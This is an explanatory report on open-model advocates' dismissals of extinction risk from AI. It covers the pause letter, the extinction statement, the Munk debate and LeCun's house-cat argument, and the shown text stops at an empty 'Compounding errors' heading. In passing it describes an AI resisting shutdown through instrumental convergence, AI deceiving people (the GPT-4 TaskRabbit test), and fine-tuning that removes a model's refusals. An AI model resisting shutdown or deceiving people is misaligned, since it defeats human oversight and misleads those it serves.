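# Dismissals of catastrophic AI risk as science fiction by advocates of open AI models

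## What the dispute is about and the words used in it

Researchers, investors and officials disagree about whether artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe as large as human extinction. Since 2023 that disagreement has become linked to a dispute over whether companies should publish their most capable models for anyone to download. Many of the best-known advocates of open release, including the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng and the investor Marc Andreessen, dismiss the catastrophe as science fiction and the warnings as fearmongering. Those giving the warnings include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with LeCun.

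The two disputes are linked because a government has grounds to forbid publishing a capable model if it could help to kill very large numbers of people, since publishing it makes that help available to everyone. If that danger is a fantasy, the ban has no benefit and most burdens those who give models away. Company strategy split along similar lines. OODA Loop, a technology news site, wrote in 2023 that Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were warning of extreme risks while closing their models to outside scrutiny, and that Meta was doing the opposite, with its AI leaders calling the fears "ridiculous". In this report, an *open-model advocate* is a person or body that publicly argues that companies should release capable models openly and that the law should not restrict them.

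### Open weights

A trained model consists mostly of numbers called weights, often hundreds of billions of them. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and lets customers send requests over the internet, so it can log or refuse requests, ban accounts, retrain the model when someone finds a flaw, or shut the model down.

A developer that publishes *open weights* gives all of this up. Anyone can download the file, run it on their own or rented machines, and modify it. A modest amount of further training can remove a model's refusals of dangerous requests. The developer does not see what the copies are doing. It can issue a corrected version, but nobody has to install it, and a licence forbidding certain uses restrains only people who respect licences or whom a court can reach. The developer also cannot recall the weights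 once they have spread. Meta offered its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for access, but within about a week, in March 2023, someone had posted the weights on a public forum, and Meta's takedown requests did not remove them from circulation.

Advocates value this permanence because no company can later withdraw an open model, raise its price or change what it will talk about. Many of them say "open source", although strictly that term also requires enough of the code and information about the training data to rebuild the model. Disagreement is strongest over *frontier models*, the most capable in existence at a given time, because releasing one may give people something that nobody outside the developer had before. *Marginal risk* is the danger a release adds beyond what existing models, tools and information already allow.

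### Three warnings under one heading

*Loss of control* is a situation in which AI systems act against human wishes and people cannot stop or correct them. At worst it would kill everyone. The chance of AI doing so is called *extinction risk*, while *existential risk* also includes a permanent collapse of civilisation. Work on *alignment* aims to prevent loss of control by making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. *Misuse* is the deliberate use of AI to cause harm, such as attacking a power grid or growing a pathogen, and it can happen even when the AI does as it is told. *Present harms* are those already happening, such as biased hiring software or fraud with cloned voices.

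*Catastrophic risk* here means the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or worse, whether through misuse or loss of control. Public usage is looser. In early 2024, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* quoted the Stanford researcher Fei-Fei Li, who counted misinformation, disruption of work, bias and invasions of privacy among AI's "catastrophic risks to society".

People who reject the warning about extinction can still accept other warnings about AI. Andreessen's essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, which his venture capital firm a16z published in June 2023, considers five common fears and rejects four of them: that AI will kill us, ruin society with harmful output, destroy jobs and deepen inequality. He calls the fifth, that AI will make it easier for bad people to do bad things, "the one I actually agree with". He proposes to deal with it by enforcing existing criminal law and using AI for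 defence, without restricting the release of models.

"I'm struggling to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk for our extinction," Ng wrote in a post reported by Fox Business in *Coursera co-founder Andrew Ng argues AI poses no ‘meaningful risk’*. But in *Existential Risk?*, a letter to his newsletter's readers, he named bias, inaccurate output, job displacement and concentration of power as real problems. Other sceptics give more weight to misuse. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* treats massive death from misuse as "a real possibility" and extinction by a rogue superintelligence as unlikely, though not impossible.

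These distinctions matter for open weights because release affects each danger differently. It affects misuse most directly, since someone with bad intentions can remove the safeguards. Loss of control could begin inside a closed laboratory, but a dangerous model is harder to shut down when thousands of people have copies. Release can either help or hurt with present harms. Outsiders can inspect an open model for bias, but they can also use it to make fake nude pictures without a filter to block them.

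### "Science fiction" as an argument

Someone who calls a scenario science fiction may mean that it cannot happen, that it is too far off to plan for, that nobody could test it, or that it came from films. Evidence that settles one of these claims may be irrelevant to the others.

Andreessen makes the most absolute claim that catastrophe is impossible. He calls the idea of AI deciding to kill humanity "a profound category error", arguing that AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, and will no more come alive than a toaster will. If he is right about what kind of thing AI is, technical progress will not change that conclusion. In the same essay he complains that believers in the danger offer no testable hypothesis and cannot say what would prove them wrong. The two charges are hard to reconcile, because a machine that kept working towards an objective against its operators'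 instructions would be evidence against his view that machines cannot have goals, whatever one called its inner state.

Ng's best-known dismissal depends on how far off the danger is. In February 2015 he said in an interview in Jezebel's *The case against killer robots* that he did not work on preventing evil AI for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. Overpopulation there might be a serious problem in hundreds of years, once people had colonised the planet. He repeated the comparison at a conference in March 2016, when he was chief scientist of the Chinese internet company Baidu; Higginbotham (2016), in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, reported that he did expect robots to take people's jobs. The comparison concedes that the problem could one day be real, so the argument depends on the accuracy of his forecast. LeCun's *house-cat claim*, that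 AI lacks abilities a cat has and that planning to control superhuman AI is therefore premature, has the same structure. By October 2024 Ng's language was harsher, and in *The Psychology of AI Doom* he described takeover scenarios as "based less on science than science fiction".

People who warn of catastrophic AI risk say their case does not depend on timing. *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, an article by the journalist Garrison Lovely in Obsolete, reports on 20 interviews with people who study or advocate AI safety and governance. In it, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell says the case "isn't about imminence".

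The charge that catastrophic AI risk is an idea borrowed from films has some historical basis, as people who take the risk seriously admit. Critch and Krueger (2020) wrote in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* that the idea first became popular as a science-fiction trope, and that sensational press coverage had put some academics off the subject. This history explains the idea's poor reputation among researchers, but it does not settle whether the idea is true, since many real technologies appeared in fiction first.

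"Don't Fear the Terminator", a September 2019 *Scientific American* article by LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador with a title taken from film, argued that intelligence alone gives AI no urge to rule. They reasoned that humans seek dominance because evolution shaped them as social animals competing to survive, and that AI did not evolve that way. Russell replied in an online debate soon afterwards that AI could resist being switched off without any such urge. A robot told to fetch coffee cannot do so once it is switched off, so it has a reason to prevent that. This illustrates *instrumental convergence*, the thesis that very different goals give an agent the same reasons to avoid shutdown and gain resources.

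Earlier in 2019, a dispute over a much weaker system, OpenAI's GPT-2, had set the tone for arguments about release. GPT-2 could write passable paragraphs of English. When OpenAI announced it in February, it published only a small version, citing the danger of fake news, spam and impersonation. Many researchers thought this was absurd or a publicity stunt. LeCun joked on Twitter that perhaps people should stop having babies, since any new human might spread fake news too. OpenAI released larger versions in stages. In August two graduate students trained and published their own copy of the full model, and in November OpenAI released the original, reporting no strong evidence of misuse so far. Advocates of open models have cited the episode ever since as a false alarm. But it was a false alarm about the misuse of a model with 1.5 billion weights, and OpenAI had not suggested that GPT-2 might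 escape human control.

### From peak oil to AI: the word "doomer"

The label "doomer" is older than the AI debate. Barry Popik, who traces the origins of American words, found it only rarely before 2005, when it caught on in an internet forum about peak oil, the point at which the world's oil production starts to decline. In February of that year a member suggested ranking fellow posters as optimists, moderates or doomers, who thought it was all over for the human race. The word implied giving up, and a month later another member disputed a colleague's description of himself as a doomer, arguing that nobody who believed effort was futile would have written a book and hundreds of posts. By 2018 users of the message board 4chan had made the doomer into a cartoon of a despairing young man, and the word soon spread to people who thought climate catastrophe was unavoidable.

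It is unclear who first applied the term to AI. People worried about AI had their own shorthand, p(doom), for the probability of catastrophe. In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been writing about the problem for two decades, published essays in which he gave humanity very poor odds. Late that year an opposing movement that called itself effective accelerationism, or e/acc, formed on Twitter. Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* describes its members as wanting faster AI progress and fearing *regulatory capture*, meaning rules that end up serving established companies instead of the public.

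In March 2023, the *pause letter* asked for a six-month halt to training systems stronger than GPT-4, and newspapers began covering the argument. Soon afterwards, Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* complained that "AI Doomerism" was becoming mainstream. Andreessen's essay followed in June, a week after the *extinction statement*, a single sentence that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

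Andreessen used "doomer" very broadly. He applied it to people who expect automation to destroy jobs and people who worry about hate speech, and he wrote that professional AI ethicists, along with safety experts, "are paid to be doomers". Many of those ethicists find talk of extinction as far-fetched as he does. Government officials later adopted the label. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, said in 2025 that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". By April 2026, he had left that post and was blaming a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' poor opinion of AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

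Lovely notes in Obsolete that most people called doomers prefer to call themselves advocates for AI safety. Some staff at safety organisations in Berkeley, however, have used "doomer" among themselves without hostility. One objection to the label is that it blurs very different beliefs. *What is an "AI doomer"?*, an entry on an explanatory website about AI safety, distinguishes the view that extinction is plausible enough to justify some sacrifice, which many researchers and heads of AI companies hold, from Yudkowsky's view that it is highly probable. Even people who share Yudkowsky's view generally think extinction is worth trying to avoid. On the oil forum the word implied resignation, which poorly describes people who spend their time lobbying for laws.

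### The speakers and their interests

Most of the prominent speakers have a company, an investment or a donor whose fortunes the outcome could affect.

| Speaker | Position | Financial interest |
|---|---|---|
| **Open-model advocates** | | |
| Yann LeCun | New York University; Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025 | Founder of AMI Labs, a start-up building *world models*: internal representations that let a system predict what its actions will do to its surroundings |
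| Andrew Ng | Stanford; formerly Google Brain and Baidu | Founder of DeepLearning.AI and LandingAI; start-up investor; Amazon director |
| Marc Andreessen | Co-founder of a16z | Stakes in AI companies, including the open-model developer Mistral; long-time Meta director |
| Clément Delangue | Head of Hugging Face | His company's business is hosting open models |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Head of Meta | Controls Meta, which published the Llama models and lives on advertising |
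| David Sacks | Former White House adviser | Technology investor; founder of an AI super PAC, a political spending committee |
| **People who warn of extinction** | | |
| Geoffrey Hinton | University of Toronto, emeritus | Worked for Google until 2023, after selling it his start-up |
| Yoshua Bengio | Université de Montréal | Founder of LawZero, a non-profit laboratory that relies on philanthropy |
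| Stuart Russell | University of California, Berkeley | Leads a research centre with grants from donors concerned about AI risk |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Machine Intelligence Research Institute | His institute lives on donations; co-author of a 2025 book on the danger |
| Dario Amodei | Head of Anthropic | Stake in a company that sells access to closed models |
| Sam Altman | Head of OpenAI | Runs a company that sells access to closed models |

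The people in this dispute are closely connected. Ng taught Altman machine learning at Stanford, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023). Much of the money on the warning side comes from *effective altruism*, a movement and donor network that tries to do the most good. Its largest AI funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), has directed more than $530 million to the cause, by the count of Justen, whose employer it funds. Most of its money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who also invested early in Anthropic. His stake was worth over $500 million when Justen wrote, and had reportedly been moved into a separate non-profit vehicle in early 2025. Moskovitz has therefore funded both warnings about AI and a company that builds it, which is one reason Anthropic divides the safety movement.

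Advocates of open models disagree with one another. Andreessen argues that technology reduces inequality and that companies' greed will spread AI's benefits to everyone. Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the teaching group fast.ai and has argued for open models, takes nearly the opposite view of companies. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), he, Seth Lazar and Arvind Narayanan wrote that AI is sure to worsen inequality, and that unscrupulous corporations and power-hungry governments will use it to undermine freedom. Sasha Luccioni, then a researcher at Hugging Face, did not call extinction impossible. In her 2023 talk *AI Is Dangerous, But Not For The Reasons You Think*, she said that nobody knows what will happen in 10 or 20 years, and asked her audience to focus instead on energy use, copying of artists' work and discrimination.

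Not all the dismissals come from people with a stake in open models. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of the industry, wrote of "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026), but insisted that AI already does harm. From the left, Lennard objected in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (2026) that talk of apocalypse distracts from data centres and AI weapons.

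*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) lists the risk from open models as one of many questions on which people in the field differ, alongside how soon AI will do most human work and whether AI companies hold undemocratic power. A person's answer to one question poorly predicts their answers to the others. For example, Elon Musk signed the pause letter and a year later had his company publish the weights of its Grok model. Connor Leahy, who helped found the open-model group EleutherAI in 2020, later became one of the most vocal people warning of extinction from AI.

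## How open-model advocates answered the pause letter and the extinction statement

Open-model advocates used many of the same arguments against the pause letter of March 2023 and the extinction statement of late May, even though only the letter proposed a policy. Both documents gave advocates fixed wording and named signers to respond to.

### What the two documents said

The pause letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), is dated 22 March. Staff at the institute, a non-profit co-founded by the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, wrote it in consultation with Bengio, Russell and the heads of several other organisations. The signers called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. They wanted a public, verifiable pause that included every key developer, and they wanted governments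 to impose it if the laboratories did not agree quickly. During the pause, developers and outside experts would write shared safety rules for independent experts to audit. The signers also wanted new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, liability for harm and public money for safety research.

The letter warns of losing control of civilisation, and also of propaganda and the loss of fulfilling jobs, but it does not use the word "extinction". It does not propose banning open weights either, and comes closest in requesting watermarking and similar systems that would help trace leaked models. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute explained that other research could continue and that existing products could stay on the market. It suggested using the amount of computation in a training run as a rough measure of a model's power.

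When Kahn (2023) reported on the letter on 29 March, in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, it had more than 1,100 signers, including Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The institute's count later reached 31,810. The early totals may be unreliable because the letter leaked before its planned release and people added false names, some maliciously.

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* followed on 30 May. Its single 22-word sentence says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center, a non-profit research group led by Dan Hendrycks, wanted to make it easier for experts to voice this concern and to show how many shared it. Goudarzi (2023) reported more than 350 signers at release. They included Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.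 The center confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*.

The extinction statement gives no probability, date or mechanism, and people could sign it for different reasons. The security expert Bruce Schneier signed although he does not think AI could cause human extinction. He explained in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he had read the statement as ranking AI with pandemics and nuclear war, as a risk to take seriously without panic.

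### LeCun and Ng against the pause

LeCun and Ng answered the pause letter in early April with a joint online broadcast titled "Why the 6-Month AI Pause Is a Bad Idea". It drew thousands of viewers, according to VentureBeat's *Titans of AI industry Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun oppose call*. A transcript, *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause*, shows that they objected to both the proposed pause and the fear behind it.

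LeCun objected to the pause mainly because he thought governments should regulate products and leave research alone. He said that a call to delay research smacked of "a new wave of obscurantism", and he compared it with the Ottoman Empire's suppression of the printing press. He accepted rules for what companies sell to the public, as with drugs, cars and aircraft. Later in the conversation, he classed GPT-4 and OpenAI's other current work as product development, complaining that the company no longer revealed how its systems worked. The pause would have covered this kind of work, the training of GPT-4's successors by a few companies, so by his own classification most of his argument against halting research did not apply to it.

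LeCun and the signers still disagreed about when to intervene. LeCun wanted developers to release a product on a small scale and fix any real harm they found, which is how cars got seat belts and better brakes. The signers wanted developers to show that a system was safe before training it, because not even its creators could reliably predict what it would do. LeCun's method works if the first serious failure is small enough to learn from, and the two camps disagree about whether that is true of AI.

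Ng argued that a pause was impossible to implement because competing companies and countries would not slow down voluntarily. He was right that they would not, as no major laboratory announced a pause. The institute had hoped that a joint commitment would relieve the competitive pressure on companies that privately wanted one. Ng thought that a law would be worse still, and called it "really terrible innovation policy". Even if a compulsory pause were bad policy, governments might still be able to enforce one. Ng himself said that AI was safer than a pathogen because governments could make companies shut down their servers if it caused harm. A government able to do that could presumably also forbid the same companies to begin a very large training run.

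Both men also said that human-level AI was too distant for the pause to matter. Ng spoke of another 30 or 50 years of progress and could not see how a short delay at the start would help. LeCun had no doubt that machines would surpass people in every domain within the next few decades, but thought chatbots' fluency made them seem closer to human intelligence than they were. He pointed out that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, while a language model had trained on about a trillion words, which would take a person 22,000 years to read at eight hours a day. He asked how anyone could design seat belts for a car that did not exist. If their forecast was right, a six-month pause would have done little to protect against superhuman AI, but the signers' concerns about propaganda and jobs did not depend on that forecast.

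The institute cited the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists agreed on limits to experiments with recombinant DNA, as proof that researchers could stop and make rules. Ng thought Asilomar had been a good idea because an engineered virus could escape and infect people, but he rejected the comparison because he saw no realistic risk that AI would escape. He argued that an AI would have to outsmart billions of people who did not want it to harm them, which he considered implausible for decades, maybe centuries.

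Ng and the letter's signers agreed on policy more than the broadcast's title suggests. Ng's "constructive" alternatives to a pause included more safety research, transparency, auditing and public funding. The signers had also asked for auditing and publicly funded safety research. In *Time to Push Back on AI Pessimism*, a letter to his newsletter's readers the following week, Ng also complained that the warnings distracted people from present problems such as bias, exaggerated what AI could do and risked slowing useful work. These complaints could all be valid even if the danger were real. He admitted that "AI doomsayers" had been better than optimists at telling the public what AI progress meant.

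### Replies to the extinction statement

LeCun answered the extinction statement on Twitter, writing that superhuman AI was nowhere near the top of the list of existential risks, largely because it did not exist yet. He added that until someone had a basic design for even dog-level AI, it was premature to discuss how to make it safe. In June he repeated the comparison to reporters. According to Citi Newsroom, he said that AI lacked even the intelligence of a dog or a cat, and that a system able to pass the American bar exam still could not load a dishwasher, which a ten-year-old could learn to do in ten minutes.

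LeCun's reply addressed the statement directly, because a risk that nobody can usefully work on yet is a poor candidate for a global priority. Hendrycks had argued against waiting in the press release, saying that pandemics had not been on the public's radar before COVID-19 and that it was not too early to set up institutions for AI. LeCun's argument is stronger for technical safety measures, which may depend on the design of the machine, than for institutions such as regulators and treaties, which take years to create and can be adapted later.

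At a press event in Paris in mid-June, LeCun called the idea that AI gravely threatens humanity "preposterously ridiculous" (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*). He said that fear of a takeover was "a projection of human nature on machines", that an AI would run in a data centre with an off switch, and that people who found a design unsafe would not build it. He compared asking now how to make human-level AI safe to asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had invented one. (Frank Whittle filed his turbojet patent in January 1930, but no engine ran until 1937.) Engineers did make jet engines extremely reliable, partly by studying crashes, but the signers of the extinction statement had compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war because they feared a failure too large to study afterwards.

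LeCun's off switch and the server shutdowns Ng mentioned offer little protection once copies of an open model have spread. Ng had nevertheless praised Meta's release of LLaMA in the April broadcast.

Three years later, Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026) reported that LeCun still considered extinction fears wrong and now also called them "extremely destructive", saying they were harming teenagers' mental health.

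Ng first replied that AI would be a key part of the solution to existential risks, VentureBeat reported. In early June, unlike most critics, he publicly asked for help understanding how AI could cause extinction and whom he should talk to. He then spoke to Hinton and Bengio. He and Hinton agreed that AI scientists needed to reach a consensus on the risks, as climate scientists had done, and that AI models understand the world to some degree. LeCun had been more skeptical, calling their understanding "extremely superficial" in the broadcast. Ng and Bengio agreed that a good next step was to describe concrete scenarios in which AI could do significant harm.

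That summer he wrote in his newsletter about scenarios people had described, in which a criminal uses AI to make a biological weapon or an AI inadvertently wipes out humans, as humans have wiped out other species. He had concluded that the arguments were vague and amounted to saying that it could happen. He wrote that he could not prove otherwise, any more than he could prove that radio signals from Earth would not lead aliens to come and destroy us.

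The complaint of vagueness was fair, because the statement gave no mechanism and Ng had asked signers for one. His comparison with aliens is weaker for the scenario of weapons made with AI. Nobody has any evidence of hostile aliens, whereas an early step towards such weapons had already happened in a laboratory. The Future of Life Institute's answers to critics cited researchers who showed in 2022 that a model for finding medicines could instead propose new biochemical weapons. Proposing a toxic molecule is a long way from making it, let alone from killing everyone, but people can break the process into steps and test them. Ng's criticism has more force against accidental extinction, for which nobody in 2023 could point to a comparable experiment.

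### The Munk Debate

On 22 June 2023 in Toronto, LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, debated Bengio and Tegmark on the motion "AI research and development poses an existential threat". The Hub (2023), a Canadian news site, published interviews with all four, recorded just before the debate.

Bengio argued mainly that once AI that is smarter than people becomes easy for many people to obtain, somebody will almost certainly instruct it in a way that leads to catastrophe, through malice or misunderstanding. This argument applies directly to open weights, which are the widest form of access. He added that instrumental convergence could lead an AI to deceive and control people. He did not know when such systems would arrive, but even 20 years would worry him, given how little people had done about climate change over several decades.

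Tegmark described three routes to disaster. An AI might relentlessly pursue a goal that conflicts with ours, or obey an owner who wants to kill as many people as possible. In the third, companies, armies and governments that hand their decisions to AI outcompete those that do not, until humans are neither in control nor economically useful. This route requires no malfunction or intent to harm.

LeCun considered safety "just another engineering problem". He said it was "science fiction" to think that someone would switch on a machine one day and find it far beyond human intelligence. Developers would start with systems much less intelligent than people, keep them in a sandbox and improve them step by step. He argued that criminals with powerful AI would face opponents who were more numerous, better funded and equipped with more powerful AI. He also recalled that engineers in the 1950s had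 seriously considered nuclear-powered cars and rockets, then abandoned them as too dangerous. The pause letter's signers had made a similar point with human cloning and eugenics. LeCun agreed that society can give up a promising technology, but he was confident that it would not need to give up AI.

In the same interview he conceded that language models of the ChatGPT type were "intrinsically unsafe", and that if scaling them up did produce human-level intelligence, the result would be unsafe too, though he did not believe that it would. He bet that more controllable systems would replace such models within five years, by mid-2028, and said that he had a potential solution which nobody had yet built or tested. His reassurance therefore applied to a future design, not to the models that companies were then scaling up.

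Mitchell argued that current systems have no desires or agency and that people project these onto anything that uses language. Her example was a widely reported test in which GPT-4 supposedly hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and lied to him to get past a check for robots. She said a human had guided the model with prompts and carried out its actions, since it could not access the web. The Future of Life Institute had cited the same test but described it more carefully than the press reports she criticised, saying GPT-4 "could be prompted into tricking" the worker. Mitchell considered misuse by bad actors the only plausible threat to humanity. She doubted that AI gave them a uniquely powerful weapon, and thought society's layers of institutions and technology would withstand such misuse.

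The motion specified neither a probability nor a date, so Mitchell could oppose it while admitting that she had no idea what AI would be like in 500 years, and Bengio could support it without knowing when the danger would arrive. *Munk AI debate confusions and possible cruxes*, by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, listed several ways the two sides had talked past each other.

Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion and 33% opposed it, and 92% said that they might change their minds. These figures come from *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, a post on the online forum LessWrong whose author openly sided with Bengio and Tegmark. A provisional result of 61% to 39% appeared during the event, but the voting system broke down at the end, so the organisers asked people to vote by email. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) gives the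 official result as a swing of three points against the motion, which implies 64% to 36%. LeCun and Mitchell won because the format rewards the side that gains votes, but nearly two-thirds of voters still saw an existential threat. An unknown number of people replied by email, so the three-point change may only reflect who replied.

### Disputing the risk, the remedy and the signers

Other critics focused more on the people giving the warnings than on the danger. Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning pioneer at Oregon State University, told VentureBeat that organisations such as the Center for AI Safety raise money by convincing donors that the risk is real. He did not question their sincerity, and he acknowledged that researchers like him also have to persuade funders. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face linked the warnings to companies' campaign for licensing. He was tempted to write a counter-letter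 but decided against it, saying that the statements had too many "logical holes" to be worth his time. Sara Hooker, who led the non-profit research group Cohere for AI, said that attention to extinction displaced work on the risks of models that millions of people already used.

LeCun's account of Bengio's motives shows how such explanations can overlook a person's stated reasons. Asked in April why his old friend had signed the pause letter, LeCun cited Bengio's politics and distrust of profit-driven companies. Bengio told The Hub in June that he had changed his mind about superhuman AI because of recent technical advances, which had come simply from using more computing power and data. Even if LeCun was right about Bengio's politics, that would not show that Bengio's reasoning was wrong.

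The replies differ in what they disputed and in how well they fit the documents:

| Reply | What it disputed | Fit with the documents |
|---|---|---|
| Regulate products, not research | Remedy | Weak: the pause covered work that LeCun himself called product development |
| A pause is unworkable | Remedy | Good for a voluntary pause; irrelevant to the extinction statement, which proposed no remedy |
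| Human-level AI is too distant | Urgency of the risk | Good for loss of control; does not cover the letter's other concerns |
| AI will have an off switch and safe goals | Risk | Good for loss of control in closed models; says little about misuse |
| The scenarios are vague | Evidence for the risk | Good for the extinction statement |
| The warnings distract from present harms | Effects of the warnings | Partial: both organisers also called for work on present harms |
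| The signers have money or power at stake | Motives | None: neither document depends on who signed it |

Some supporters of open models signed one or both documents. Emad Mostaque headed Stability AI, which had released the weights of its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022. The Decoder named him among the signers of the pause letter, and he also signed the extinction statement, as did Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister and a long-time programmer of free software. Their signatures were consistent with support for open models, since a pause on training systems stronger than GPT-4 would have left Stable Diffusion and every other published model available. In October 2023, LeCun and Ng signed a statement organised by Mozilla that presented open models as a route to safety.

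## The argument that AI is less capable than a house cat

LeCun told the Google executive James Manyika in their *Learning Abstractions* (2026) that he still expects machines to match humans in every domain eventually. He argues against worrying about loss of control now because current systems lack basic abilities that even a cat has. He supports this argument with two calculations, one about data and one about errors, and with a proposal for a different kind of AI.

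### The house-cat post and the interview

In May 2024 Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's research on controlling superhuman AI, resigned and wrote that people urgently needed to work out how to control systems much smarter than themselves. In an X post reproduced in Decision Management Community's *Yann LeCun: "Distorted view of reality"*, LeCun replied that they would first need at least "the beginning of a hint of a design" for an AI more intelligent than a house cat. He had used turbojets as an analogy the year before, and now compared Leike to someone in 1925 demanding urgent work on controlling transoceanic jet airliners. He expected AI to take years to become as smart as cats, and more years to become as smart as humans.

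Christopher Mims of the *Wall Street Journal* interviewed LeCun that October for an article, and Clark (2024) reused its headline, *This AI Pioneer Thinks AI Is Dumber Than a Cat*. When Mims asked whether AI would soon be powerful enough to endanger people, LeCun called the idea "complete B.S.", according to Mind Matters. Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research* reports that he credited cats with a mental model of the physical world, persistent memory, some ability to reason and the ability to plan, and thought the best AI models, including Meta's, had none of these. He thought the models seemed to reason because they had memorised so much. TechSpot quoted him as saying that language models show that "you can manipulate language and not be smart".

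LeCun had named the same four abilities in March 2024, in an interview published as Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, where he conceded that language models might have them in "a very primitive way". He also cited Moravec's paradox, the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that chess and calculus are easy for computers, but things people do without thinking, such as picking up an object, are hard. If that is right, a high score on a bar exam is poor evidence that a machine is close to human intelligence, because exams test what is easy for computers.

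### From "not yet" to "premature"

Laid out in steps, the argument is:

1. A cat has a model of the physical world, persistent memory, some reasoning and some planning.
2. Current AI systems lack these abilities or have them only in a primitive form.
3. An AI system could escape human control only if it had them at a much higher level than a cat.
4. Nobody has a design for such a system, and progress from cat level to human level will take years.
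5. Engineers cannot usefully work on controlling a machine until they have some idea of its design.
6. Work on controlling superhuman AI is therefore premature.

Premises 1 to 4 establish only that the danger is not here yet. The conclusion "premature" depends on premise 5, which someone could reject while accepting LeCun's whole account of current AI. Bengio told the *Journal* that he hoped LeCun was right, but governments should be involved anyway.

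Whether waiting is sensible depends on how long it takes to work out how to control superhuman AI. If that takes 15 years, and superhuman AI arrives 10 years after the first cat-level design, researchers who waited for that design before starting would finish five years late. LeCun told Fridman that human-level systems would take "at least a decade and probably much more", but his argument also requires an estimate of how long the safety work would take.

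LeCun answers that the two will advance together. In an earlier exchange, quoted in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, he said that getting safety slightly wrong may hurt some people, as cars and aeroplanes have, but will not wipe out humanity. People who warn of extinction dispute that last claim. Aviation also offers an example of early preparation, since governments signed the Chicago Convention, the basis of international air safety rules, in 1944, eight years before the first jet airliner carried paying passengers. They could do this because much of the convention applies regardless of an aircraft's engine type.

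Premise 3 is hard to reconcile with LeCun's own view of intelligence. He told Fridman that intelligence is a collection of skills that nobody can measure on a single scale, and that orangutans are smarter than humans at some of the things they do to survive in a forest. By the same reasoning, a machine could be much worse than a cat at judging a jump and much better than any human at finding flaws in software, so it could become dangerous without passing through a cat-level stage. Yet LeCun predicted in the same interview that developers would first build systems "as smart as a cat" and then work their way up.

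The argument also leaves out misuse. A person who wants to cause harm can supply the planning and the knowledge of the physical world that a model lacks.

### What a four-year-old has seen

LeCun blames the missing abilities largely on language models' training data. In his calculation for Fridman, he started with the text used to train a large model, about 10^13 tokens (words or pieces of words). At two bytes per token, that is 2 × 10^13 bytes.

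A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 58 million seconds. LeCun estimated that the optic nerve carries about 20 million bytes per second, so the child has taken in roughly 10^15 bytes, about 50 times as much as the text. He concluded that people get most of their knowledge, and animals all of theirs, by observing the physical world and acting in it. Babies, for example, discover gravity before they can talk. He told Manyika that most six-month-olds have not worked out that everything falls, while ten-month-olds have, and are fascinated by a helium balloon because it doesn't. Dina (2026) reported in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that LeCun was still comparing chatbots with four-year-olds at a conference in Paris in July 2026.

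The factor of 50 is sensitive to the estimate of how much data the eyes take in. *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*, a post that checks his arithmetic, cites an estimate of about 2 million bytes per second for both eyes together, which would reduce the child's lead to a factor of about five.

A more serious problem is that the number of bytes is a poor measure of how much there is to learn from them. By LeCun's method, an hour spent staring at the ceiling comes to 72 billion bytes, while a physics textbook contains a few million. Fridman made a version of this objection, saying that language is already highly compressed. LeCun partly agreed. He said that text might hold more information per byte but is also less redundant, and that his preferred training method, *self-supervised learning*, relies on redundancy. In this method, a system learns by predicting a hidden part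 of its input from the rest, which is possible only when the parts are related. His reply is reasonable, but it makes the kind of data matter more than the amount, so the factor of 50 no longer adds much to his argument.

The two men then disagreed about whether text contains common sense. Fridman thought a system could learn how gravity works from a trillion jokes about people knocking over cups. LeCun answered that people rarely write down what everybody knows, so most of what babies learn is absent from text. Neither offered a measurement to support his view. Children born blind also learn that objects fall, which is a difficulty for any argument based on eyesight alone, although LeCun says touch has a bandwidth similar to that of vision.

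At most, the comparison shows that text is not enough, and companies now also train many of their main models on images and sound. LeCun regarded the early versions of this as "cheating", because they used language as a crutch for weak vision, and he doubted that such systems would reach even a cat's understanding of the world. That judgement is based on how the systems learn, which the byte count does not measure.

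### Compounding errors

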